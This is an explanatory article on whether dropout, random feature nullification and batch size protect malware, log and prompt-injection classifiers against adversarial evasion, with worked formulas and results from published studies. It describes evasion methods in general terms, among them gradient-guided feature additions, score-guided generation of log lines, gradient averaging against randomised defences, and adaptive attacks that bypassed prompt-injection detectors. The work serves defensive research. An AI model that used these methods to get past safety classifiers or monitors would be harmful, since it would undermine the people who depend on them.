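# Does training regularisation protect security classifiers against unseen adversarial inputs?

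## Security classifiers, regularisation and the kinds of unseen input

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an input as malicious or benign. The input may be a program, a log line, network traffic or a prompt sent to a language model. Regularisation refers to the choices developers make to limit how closely the model fits the examples it is trained on. Some are penalties in the training objective, while others are settings of the training procedure, such as the batch size (the number of examples each update averages over). Developers usually tune these choices by the model's score on data set aside before training.

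A setting that scores well on that portion suits more inputs of the same kind. Whether it also protects the classifier against someone trying to evade it depends a good deal on what the attacker can change. Three published detectors show how much that varies.

### Three detectors and their attackers

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android applications, of which 5,560 are malicious. They represented each application as a list of 545,333 zeros and ones, where a one means that the application has a certain property, such as requesting a given permission or containing a given network address. The average application has 48 of these properties. The network estimates the probability that an application is benign and the probability that it is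 malicious, and the higher one decides the label. The attacker wants malware to pass as benign and still work. Grosse and colleagues therefore let the attacker add up to 20 properties but remove none. The attacker could add them only through the manifest, the file in which an Android application declares its components and permissions, because an extra line there does not interfere with what the program does.

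The second detector works on authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where each line gives a time, the users and computers involved, the type of logon and whether it succeeded. Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, trained a model on one day of these lines to predict each word from the words before it. The summed prediction error is the line's anomaly score, so an unusual line scores high. Their attacker sees only these scores, either from a copy of the detector or from its live output. A second network generates entirely new log lines and uses their scores to shift, over 100,000 steps, towards lines that score low.

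That is easier than hiding an intrusion, because Steverson and colleagues did not require the generated lines to record any malicious act. An intruder may also be unable to write log lines at will. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a newer log detector, offers no defence against anyone who can alter, fabricate or suppress log entries. It examines padding, in which the intruder mixes malicious actions with ordinary activity until the session as a whole looks normal. It ranks padding as a stronger practical threat than contaminating the data used for retraining.

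Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, built detectors for malicious prompts from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to make a language model break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or document that the model processes. The detectors apply a linear classifier to the language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message to estimate the probability that the text is malicious. The attacker here has more freedom than the other two, because the text can have any wording or length as long as it still works on the language model behind the detector.

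### One training step, and what regularisation adds

Neural networks like the first two learn by variants of stochastic gradient descent. Write $\theta_t$ for all the model's weights after $t$ steps, $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer $y$. One step draws a batch $S_t$ of $B$ training examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch:

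$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. For the malware detector, $y_i$ is an application's label, and for the log detector it is the next word in the line.

Many such steps push down $L(\theta)$, the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The developer cares about something else, the expected loss on fresh inputs from the distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ that produced the training examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two:

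$$\text{gap}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - L(\theta)$$

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples, so its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new inputs does not. Large networks can easily do this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and neither of the two regularisers being compared, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Adding a weight penalty raised test accuracy to 86.03%, and randomly cropping the training images instead raised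 it to 89.31%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that added regularisers can improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

An explicit regulariser deliberately changes the objective or the model. The simplest is a penalty $R(\theta) = \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights, which turns the update into $\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta\nabla_\theta (L + R)$. Implicit regularisation comes from the training procedure, without an added term. The batch size, the learning rate and the moment at which training stops all influence which of the many well-fitting sets of weights the procedure reaches, and the effect can resemble that of a penalty. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) proposed the idea because capacity alone could not explain why test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size they needed to fit the training data perfectly, even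 with 5% of the labels randomised. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure the effect by fitting a penalty $R$ to the difference between the actual training update and the one that the loss gradient alone would produce. In simple cases the method recovers the penalties that theory predicts.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between explicit and implicit regularisation. Rudoler and colleagues count dropout, which sets randomly chosen units or inputs to zero during training, as implicit, whereas Zhang and colleagues count it as explicit. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) criticises this inconsistency and defines a regularising effect as implicit if it comes from something not designed to limit the model's capacity. By that definition, dropout is explicit and batch size is implicit. A developer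 who doubles the batch size to save time therefore also changes the regularisation, whether or not they meant to.

The relevant settings are the dropout rate, the batch size, the learning rate, the strength of the weight penalty (often called weight decay) and, less commonly, the amount of noise developers add to the gradient. Not every detector has all of them. Fomin's main classifier is a logistic regression whose solver uses no random batches, so the weight penalty is the only one of these settings to tune. Researchers also don't always tune the settings they have. Grosse and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 50% and batches of 1,000 based on previous experience, without an exhaustive search.

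### Four meanings of "unseen"

Papers on security classifiers often report results on "unseen" data, a term that covers at least four situations. The malware detector can illustrate each of them.

The mildest kind of unseen input is a new sample from the same sources as the training data. For example, a developer might set aside a random tenth of the DREBIN applications, train on the rest and measure accuracy on that tenth. These applications are new to the model, but they come from the same collection and period as the training data and mostly belong to the same malware families.

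Inputs may instead come from a new source, family or period. This is distribution shift, and it happens whether or not anyone is targeting the classifier. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) splits 3.2 million files, including Android applications, by date, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. The test weeks contain 2,709 files from 75 malware families that are absent from the training weeks. The same shift occurs when a DREBIN detector classifies a file from a malware family first released after its training data ended.

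An unseen attack is a method of disguise that played no part in training or tuning the classifier. If the developers train on malware disguised by a tool that adds manifest entries one at a time, a different tool that copies a block of entries from a popular game would be an unseen attack. But if they chose the dropout rate by trying several values against the second tool, that tool is no longer unseen, even though none of its output was in the training set.

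An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular finished classifier. Grosse and colleagues' procedure, for example, computes how strongly each permitted manifest entry would push the trained network's output towards "benign", adds the entry with the strongest push, and repeats until the label flips or it has added 20 entries. It caused networks with two layers of 200 units, trained on batches containing 30% to 50% malware, to misclassify between 63% and 69% of the malware they had previously caught. Steverson and colleagues' attack on the log detector is also adaptive, but it uses the detector's scores and needs no access to its weights.

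Those malware figures are ten years old. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found the widely used 2018 EMBER classifier much easier to evade than modern ones, and none of the generators it tried seemed able to evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. This doesn't show whether an attacker could succeed by building a new generator to target a particular modern classifier. Recent results for prompts are worse. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

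The four kinds of unseen input do not form a scale on which passing a higher test implies passing the lower ones. An adaptive attack can use a familiar method. For example, a network that has had adversarial training, in which it learns from adversarial inputs generated during training, may face the same algorithm after deployment, now optimised against its final weights. Some test sets also fall between the categories. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal initially detected. These files evaded many products, but nobody designed them to evade the classifier that a researcher now wants to test.

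### Why a held-out split speaks only to the first meaning

The usual justification for held-out data is a statistical guarantee. Suppose the developer draws $n$ inputs independently from the distribution that will also produce all later inputs, and doesn't use them for training or tuning. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is then within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the true one with a probability of at least 95%. For 10,000 inputs, that is 1.4 percentage points. The theory of the generalisation gap relies on the same assumption about later inputs, because the expectation in its definition is only over $p_{\text{data}}$.

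The premise is fragile even without an attacker. On one of Fomin's datasets, half of it malicious, the prompt detector reached 94.5% accuracy when its training data included other samples from that dataset, and 69.1% when Fomin excluded the whole dataset from training. On another dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different sets of prompts, so the exact differences deserve little weight. A random split could not have revealed the larger drop, because it puts samples from every dataset in both the training and test sets.

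An attacker breaks the premise deliberately. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) makes this precise with a true-or-false variable $A$ that records whether an attacker has manipulated a sample. The inputs of class $y$ that arrive after deployment are then a mixture:

$$p(x \mid y) = P(A{=}\text{F} \mid y)\; p(x \mid y, A{=}\text{F}) \;+\; P(A{=}\text{T} \mid y)\; p(x \mid y, A{=}\text{T})$$

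Only the untouched part, with $A=\text{F}$, keeps the distribution of the training data, and a held-out split measures performance on that part. The attacker chooses the other part, within limits on what they can change that can be wide. DREBIN has about 234,000 manifest properties, so an attacker can choose 20 additions to a single piece of malware in roughly $10^{89}$ ways. Performance on the held-out applications is very weak evidence of how the network labels the modified malware, and the attacker needs only one version that evades detection.

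The independence assumption also fails. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attacker who tries ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake and sends only that input from then on. If the classifier has a 2% error rate, the search takes 50 attempts on average. Over 10,000 inputs, the error rate is about 99.5%, even though nobody has crafted an adversarial input. A malware author who can test files against a copy of the detector is well placed to do this, because one file that passes can go to any number of victims.

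Regularisation may still help against attacks. According to Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade than a properly regularised one designed with security in mind. But this claim is about how a model distributes its reliance over its inputs, and only an experiment that includes an attack can test it.

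### Accuracy, AUC and the cost of false alarms

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier labels correctly when no attacker has changed them. Robust accuracy is the same share for inputs that a stated attack has produced under a stated limit, such as 20 added manifest entries. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without the attack and the limit, because a weaker attack or a tighter limit makes a classifier look better.

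Accuracy of either kind can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Arp and colleagues twice trained an Android malware detector on 10,000 benign applications from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. With malware from Chinese app markets, the detector had an accuracy of 99.4% and caught 96.4% of the malware. With malware from Google Play, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the share of malware caught fell to 84.6%.

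Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input raises an alarm. The detection rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate) is the share of malicious inputs above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs above it. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Steverson and colleagues' detector without dropout had an AUC of 0.991 for picking out the activity of a red team, people who attack a network to test it. Its AUC for telling real log lines from the attacker's generated ones was 0.165, so in about five pairs out of six the generated line looked less suspicious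 than the real one.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that no operator could tolerate. Many security papers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of malicious inputs caught at the threshold where, say, 0.1% of benign inputs raise an alarm. *PromptShield* (2025) evaluates prompt-injection detectors at low false-positive rates. It considers one popular detector, PromptGuard, unfit for practical use at a setting that catches 22.8% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless inputs. A threshold set on one source of data may also produce a different false-positive rate on another. At the same nominal threshold, Fomin's detector flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one benign dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another, each time with that dataset kept out of training.

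Even small false-positive rates matter because attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are malicious, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 99 of them but also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign inputs, or about ten false alarms for each true one. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that ratio, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would bring it to about one to one. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred benign events. The Los Alamos logs contain between 4 and 8 million lines a day, and fewer than one line in 100,000 belongs to the red team. A 1% false-positive rate there would mean 40,000 to 80,000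 false alarms a day, at least a thousand for every true one.

The same arithmetic applies to any comparison of training settings under attack. A classifier that calls everything malicious is impossible to evade, so a setting that only makes a model more likely to call inputs malicious will look like a defence. For example, when Grosse and colleagues raised the share of malware in one network's training batches from 30% to 40%, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 35%, but the false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 5.8%. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of that gain would remain at an equal false-positive rate.

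## Dropout and the random removal of input features

Dropout randomly switches off units in a chosen layer during training, with a new draw for each example at every step. It sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving outputs by $1/(1-p)$. The training procedure computes the loss and gradient on this thinned network, then updates the weights. After training, the network uses all its units without rescaling.

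Multiplying the surviving units' outputs by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the dropout rate, keeps the average signal the same in training and in use. At a rate of 50%, about half the units survive and their outputs are doubled. At 90%, about one in ten survives and its output is multiplied by ten. Developers mostly apply dropout to hidden layers, but they can also apply it to the inputs. For the DREBIN malware detector, input dropout at 50% would hide a new random selection of about 24 of an average application's 48 properties in each training step.

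### The variance that dropout adds to a score

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed this noise for classifiers that add up weighted inputs into a score, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Dropout multiplies each input by a random factor $m_i$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[m_i] = (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p} = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(m_i) = \mathbb{E}[m_i^2] - 1 = \frac{1}{1-p} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

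The draws are independent, so their variances add up. The noisy score $\tilde{s}$ has the same mean as the original and a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

The variance of the score depends on the squares of the weights, so a score that comes from one large weight is noisier than the same score built from several small ones. For three inputs that all equal 1, the weights $(3,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ both give a score of 3. At $p = 0.5$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1, so the variances are 9 and 3, respectively. At $p = 0.9$ the factor is 9, so they are 81 and 27.

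Noise in the score costs something because the usual losses curve upwards, so an unlucky draw adds more loss than a lucky one saves. Suppose the input is malicious and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, as in logistic regression. Without dropout, both sets of weights have a loss of 0.05. With 50% dropout, the average loss is 0.35 for $(3,0,0)$ and 0.14 for $(1,1,1)$, and training therefore moves towards the second. For logistic regression as a whole, Wager and colleagues approximate the added loss as

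$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{\text{examples}} q(1-q)\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

where $q$ is the predicted probability that the example is malicious. This resembles an ordinary penalty on the squared weights, except that the data decide how much each weight costs.

The pressure to spread the weights has a limit. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the exact penalty stays bounded when a single weight grows indefinitely. In the example, replacing $(3,0,0)$ with $(30,0,0)$ multiplies the variance by 100, but the average loss at 50% dropout stays at 0.35. This is because half the draws remove the input and leave a score of 0 whatever the weight, and the other half already had almost no loss. The penalty is even less predictable in networks with several layers. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), it can be negative and often fails to rise steadily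 with the dropout rate, so results at 50% are a poor guide to results at 90%.

### Random removals and chosen changes

The argument for dropout as a defence rests on this spreading. If an attacker removes the first input, the score of the $(3,0,0)$ detector drops from 3 to 0, while the $(1,1,1)$ detector still scores 2. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses 30% dropout and suggests that it may help because the model cannot rely too heavily on one feature pathway that an attacker could exploit.

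However, many attacks on malware detectors only add features. A feature that is absent from an example has $x_i = 0$, so its weight, however large, adds nothing to the variance on that example. If a detector finds 100 suspicious properties in a file, each with a weight of 0.03, the score is 3, and with 50% dropout its standard deviation is only 0.3. Ten absent properties with weights of −0.4 each would not change that standard deviation, but an attacker who adds all ten brings the score to −1.

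Training does put some pressure on those weights through other files in which the properties occur. For rare properties the pressure is slight, which Wager and colleagues count as an advantage of dropout. In their simulation, 50 features carried all the useful information, each active in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 other features were noise. On test examples with an active useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an ordinary squared-weight penalty. A network address that occurs only in a few benign applications is a feature of this kind. It helps on held-out data, but a malware author can easily copy it. Input dropout could therefore leave a linear detector more exposed to additions than a uniform penalty would.

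Random removal also differs from an attack because its effects partly cancel. Some removals lower the score, others raise it, and the rescaling restores the mean. An attacker picks changes that all move the score in the same direction. A detector can therefore tolerate the random loss of half its inputs and still fail when an attacker changes ten.

### Six log detectors under attack

Steverson and colleagues trained six versions of their authentication-log detector that differed only in dropout rate. Each was a small transformer, a network that uses all the earlier words in a line to predict the next one, and was trained on day 8 of the Los Alamos logs. The researchers measured how well the anomaly scores identified red-team activity on day 9. They then trained a separate generator against each detector, using only the detector's scores, and measured how well the detector could still tell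 real log lines from generated ones. Before the generators were trained, all six detectors did this almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99.

| Dropout rate | Red-team detection AUC, no attack | AUC for real against generated lines, after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.991 | 0.165 |
| 10% | 0.992 | 0.272 |
| 30% | 0.992 | 0.329 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.277 |
| 70% | 0.987 | 0.422 |
| 90% | 0.933 | 0.680 |

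Only the detector with 90% dropout did better than guessing after the attack. A generator can repeat one successful line many times, which might distort the comparison, so Steverson and colleagues repeated the measurement with every generated line unique. No AUC changed by more than 0.006.

A developer would have missed the detector trained with 90% dropout through ordinary tuning. Choosing by red-team AUC would have led them to 10% or 30%, and choosing by the loss on day 9 would have led them to no dropout. Transformers normally use 10% to 30%.

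The drop in AUC from 0.991 to 0.933 with 90% dropout is also larger in practice than it looks. At an AUC of 0.991, on average 0.9% of ordinary lines score above a red-team line. At 0.933, 6.7% do. With 4 to 8 million lines a day, the number of ordinary lines ranked above a typical red-team line rises from 36,000–72,000 to about 270,000–540,000.

It is hard to say how much of the trend is due to dropout, because Steverson and colleagues report only one detector per rate and one generator per detector. The dip from 0.329 to 0.277 between 30% and 50% dropout may be chance, and if so, a gap of 0.05 elsewhere in the table may be too. The jump to 0.680 is much bigger, but it comes from a single pair of models. Steverson and colleagues suggest that dropout works like an ensemble, a group of models that vote, whose joint decision rule is harder to reverse-engineer.

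Another possible explanation is that the attack on the 90% detector was slower to learn or badly tuned. The six detectors produce scores on different scales, and in the published update rule the size of each learning step depends on differences between scores. However, all six generators had the same learning rate and trained for 100,000 steps. If this explanation is correct, a longer or better-tuned attack would close some of the gap.

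### Dropout and feature nullification on Windows audit logs

The other main experiment points the opposite way. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, trained networks on Windows audit logs of running programs. They reduced each log to 10,000 zeros and ones, each showing whether a certain event, or a sequence of up to three events, occurred. The training set had 14,399 benign and 11,679 malicious samples, and the test set had 3,000 of each.

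Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the network and uses its gradient to choose which features to add to a malicious sample. As in the DREBIN attack, the attacker can only add features, in this case at most ten. Typical additions make the program load a few more system libraries. Wang and colleagues built a new set of modified malware against each network and used the term "resistance" for the share that the network still labelled correctly, which is its robust accuracy under this attack.

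The standard network had a clean accuracy of 93.99% and a resistance of 30.00%. An otherwise identical network with 50% dropout had a clean accuracy of 93.16% and a resistance of 13.96%. Dropout therefore lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point but reduced resistance to the attack by more than half.

Wang and colleagues proposed a related method called random feature nullification. For each sample, it draws a nullification rate close to a chosen average, picks that share of the 10,000 features at random and sets them to zero. Unlike ordinary dropout, which stops after training, nullification continues when the classifier is in use, so the attacker can't know which features the network will see.

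With an average rate of 80%, this network reached a resistance of 62.30% and a clean accuracy of 93.08%. Lower rates helped less, with resistance of 36.46% at a rate of 10% and 51.43% at 50%. A rate of 90% increased resistance to 64.86% but reduced clean accuracy to 90.88%. Combining the method with adversarial training raised resistance to 68.77%.

The 62.30% may be less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues chose the 80% rate from the results of this sweep, then reused the same 62.30% in the comparison with other methods, without testing their choice on a fresh attack. Also, according to the paper's appendix, the network with nullification used 50% dropout and trained for 15 passes over the data, while the standard network used no dropout and trained for 20, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of nullification.

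The paper repeats the comparison on images, where the attacker shifts every pixel by up to a fixed amount. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dropout raised resistance from 8.19% to 19.51% at the smallest of three shifts, but only from 0.01% to 0.96% at the largest, which is of no practical use. The paper also claims an improvement for CIFAR-10, but its figures are mixed. Dropout lowered resistance from 19.48% to 17.43% at the smallest shift and raised it from 10.68% to 16.40% at the largest. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

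### Why the two experiments disagree

With 50% dropout, one experiment found a gain over no dropout and the other found a large loss. Their designs differ in nearly every respect.

| | Authentication logs | Windows audit logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Rank log lines by how unusual they are, without labels | Label a program as malicious or benign |
| Attacker's knowledge | The detector's scores | The whole model |
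| Permitted changes | Entirely new lines | Up to 10 added features in existing malware |
| Dropout rates | 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% | 0 and 50% |
| Measure of success | AUC for real against generated lines | Share of modified malware caught |
| Models per setting | One reported | One reported |

The attacker's knowledge of the model probably matters. A generator that receives only scores has to find by trial and error which inputs evade the detector, and less informative scores slow it down. An attacker with the full model can compute the exact gradient, because an ordinary dropout network is deterministic once training ends. This would explain why dropout helped the log detector and failed to help the malware classifier, but not why it made the malware classifier worse.

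The permitted changes may explain that. Additions exploit weights on absent features, and the variance formula implies that dropout penalises those weights little. But the formula applies to linear scores with dropout on the inputs, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which layers they applied dropout to.

The two networks may also differ in how readily they label programs benign, and Wang and colleagues report no false-positive rates. If the dropout network simply labelled fewer programs malicious, some of the 16-point gap would disappear when the networks were compared at the same false-positive rate. Chance in the choice of 3,000 test samples could explain about two points of the gap. Chance in a single training run could explain more, but measuring how much would require repeated training.

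In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detectors with one to five hidden layers. They trained the detectors on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public set of network traffic records, and attacked them with three methods that use the model's gradient. Dropout of 50% made only a marginal difference compared with none, a result that falls between the two earlier ones. The five-layer network became slightly harder to fool with dropout, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

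Those intervals appear to pool results over different attack strengths, feature counts and activation functions (the nonlinear step in each unit), so they would be wide even if dropout had a consistent effect. Comparing matched pairs of networks with and without dropout would test the effect more precisely. The attacks also change the traffic features directly, with no check that anyone could send such traffic. Still, a loss as large as the one on the Windows logs would probably have shown up.

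elShehaby and Matrawy compared only two dropout settings. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains malware or intrusion detectors at a range of dropout rates and attacks each one. *Privacy-Aware Framework of Robust Malware Detection in Indoor Robots* (2025) does include a range of rates, and finds about 30% best. Its "attack F1 score" combines precision and recall on the attack events in its data, which is a measure of ordinary detection. The log detectors of Steverson and colleagues also did their best ordinary work at 10% to 30% dropout, and at those rates the generator beat them easily.

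Neither group picked a rate using one attack and then tested the finished model against a different one, which limits what their experiments show about unseen attacks. Steverson and colleagues used one type of generator, and Wang and colleagues used one way of choosing additions.

### Whether randomness at test time protects or only hides the gradient

Random feature nullification had by far the best result on the Windows logs. Its designers attribute this to the attacker not knowing which features the network has discarded. To find the most damaging features, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but that gradient depends on the discarded features, which the network picks at random each time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker can do no better than draw one set of features to discard, compute the gradient for that set and hope that it resembles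 the real one.

This is a warning sign for gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because an attack's gradients are uninformative, although adversarial inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to deal with random defences. The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and takes the average. If $m$ stands for the random removal and $x \odot m$ for the input that remains, then

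$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_m\big[\ell(f(x \odot m), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x \odot m), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x\, \ell(f(x \odot m_j), y)$$

The average points towards changes that work for most draws, and the attacker never has to guess the next one.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and attacked those that relied on randomness by averaging gradients over several random draws. One of these defences, stochastic activation pruning, is close to dropout that stays on at test time, except that a unit's chance of removal depends on the size of its output. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single draw. Athalye and colleagues fixed a numerical fault, averaged over ten draws at each of many steps, and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without changing any pixel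 by more than about 3% of its range. Accuracy was below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten tries. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its accuracy was 32.8% under a weaker attack and 0% under the averaged attack.

They also list symptoms of masked gradients, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or attackers without access to the model doing better than those with it. The absence of these symptoms is only weak evidence that gradients are not masked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises treating the list as a sufficient test, and notes that random noise in a network often makes it only appear robust.

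The evaluation of random feature nullification has the weakness that Athalye and colleagues exposed, because its attacker relies on one random draw. We do not know how much of the 62.30% would survive an attack averaged over many draws. At a rate of 80%, nullification lets only two of the attacker's ten additions reach the network on average, but it removes the malware's own telltale features at the same rate. In a linear detector with a threshold of zero, if ten additions move the full score from 3 to −1, they move the expected score under nullification from 0.6 to −0.2, so the label still flips on average. Lasting protection would have to come from what the network learns during training with so few features, for example to rely on many weak signals.

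Randomness at classification time can even help an attacker who can submit a file more than once. Modified malware got past this network at an average rate of 37.7%. If a modified file had that chance of passing on each random draw, an attacker who submitted it three times would have a 76% chance of getting it through at least once. The real figure depends on whether the same files pass each time, which cannot be determined from the published average.

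Tests on Android malware have been less favourable to nullification. Li, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *HashTran-DNN*, tried it against four attacks and found it "not effective against any of the four". These were transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on a substitute model to use on the target. They don't need the target's gradient, so hiding it offers no protection. Li and colleagues argue that nullification cannot remove all the important features, and that the attacker can exploit those that remain. Their findings call for some caution because they were promoting a rival defence.

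Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), who had no defence of their own to promote, compared twelve attacks and four defences in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*. They found that the effect of nullification depended strongly on the attack. It reduced the share of malware that evaded detection from 100% to 86.3% for one attack and from 96.1% to 51.0% for another. These figures come from only about 50 malicious applications, but the difference is large enough to matter. A developer who had tested only the second attack would have expected the defence to stop nearly half of all attempts.

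### Random removal with a guarantee

Random removal can provide protection that doesn't depend on hiding anything. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that image classifiers trained with most of their pixels missing became more robust to several kinds of change, at a small cost in accuracy. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, turned the idea into a proof. Their classifier labels many randomly thinned copies of an input and returns the majority vote. Each copy keeps $k$ of the $d$ features. If an attacker changes at most $\rho$ features, a copy that keeps none of them is exactly the same as before, and so is its vote. The share of copies that keep at least one changed feature is at most

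$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

No attack within the limit of $\rho$ changes can shift the vote by more than $\Delta$, so a label with a share above $0.5 + \Delta$ before the attack still wins after it. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights, averages over any number of draws or uses a method not yet invented. For unseen attacks, this is a far stronger assurance than a high score against a known attack, though it does not cover attacks that make more than $\rho$ changes. In practice the classifier estimates the vote from a finite sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of error.

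On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy of an image. The classifier was still right about 97% of the time, and for more than half of the images they could guarantee that changing any eight pixels would not change the label.

The formula also shows that the Windows experiment was far from a guarantee. With 80% of 10,000 features removed and ten additions allowed, $\Delta$ is about 0.89, so even a unanimous vote would guarantee nothing. To bring $\Delta$ below 0.5, each copy could keep at most about 670 features, and the detector would have to recognise malware from so few features almost every time. Wang and colleagues also classified each sample from one random draw, without a vote.

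*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies a related method, randomised smoothing, to malware. This method likewise classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. In one experiment with MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, the ordinary classifier became less accurate as the researchers corrupted more of each file. At 40% noise, its accuracy was 65.54% and it labelled almost everything as malware. The smoothed classifier mislabelled far fewer harmless files as malware. The experiment measured tolerance of noise, which is easier to withstand than bytes a malware author picks for their effect on the classifier.

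## Batch size and learning rate

Each training step uses only a sample of the data, so training involves randomness even without deliberate additions such as dropout. The batch size and learning rate control this randomness. Developers often choose both for speed, but experiments on images have linked them to large differences in robustness.

### Why η/B sets the noise scale

The gradients of single examples differ widely, so the average over a batch of $B$ examples can be far from the average over the whole training set. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients and $\hat{g}$ is the batch average, then

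$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] = \nabla L(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{g}) \approx \frac{\Sigma}{B}$$

Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the typical error of the batch average.

A step changes the weights by $-\eta\hat{g}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and so adds noise with covariance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$. A lower learning rate reduces this noise, but the weights then need more steps to move equally far. Over $1/\eta$ steps, the noise adds up to

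$$\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\,\Sigma}{B} = \frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

The ratio $\eta/B$ therefore sets the noise scale of training. This holds only for plain stochastic gradient descent with steps so short that the gradient hardly changes over several of them. Many developers add momentum, which makes each step follow a running total of past gradients. Each update multiplies that total by $\mu$ before adding the new gradient. Under a steady gradient, momentum lengthens the steps by a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$, or tenfold at the common value of $\mu = 0.9$.

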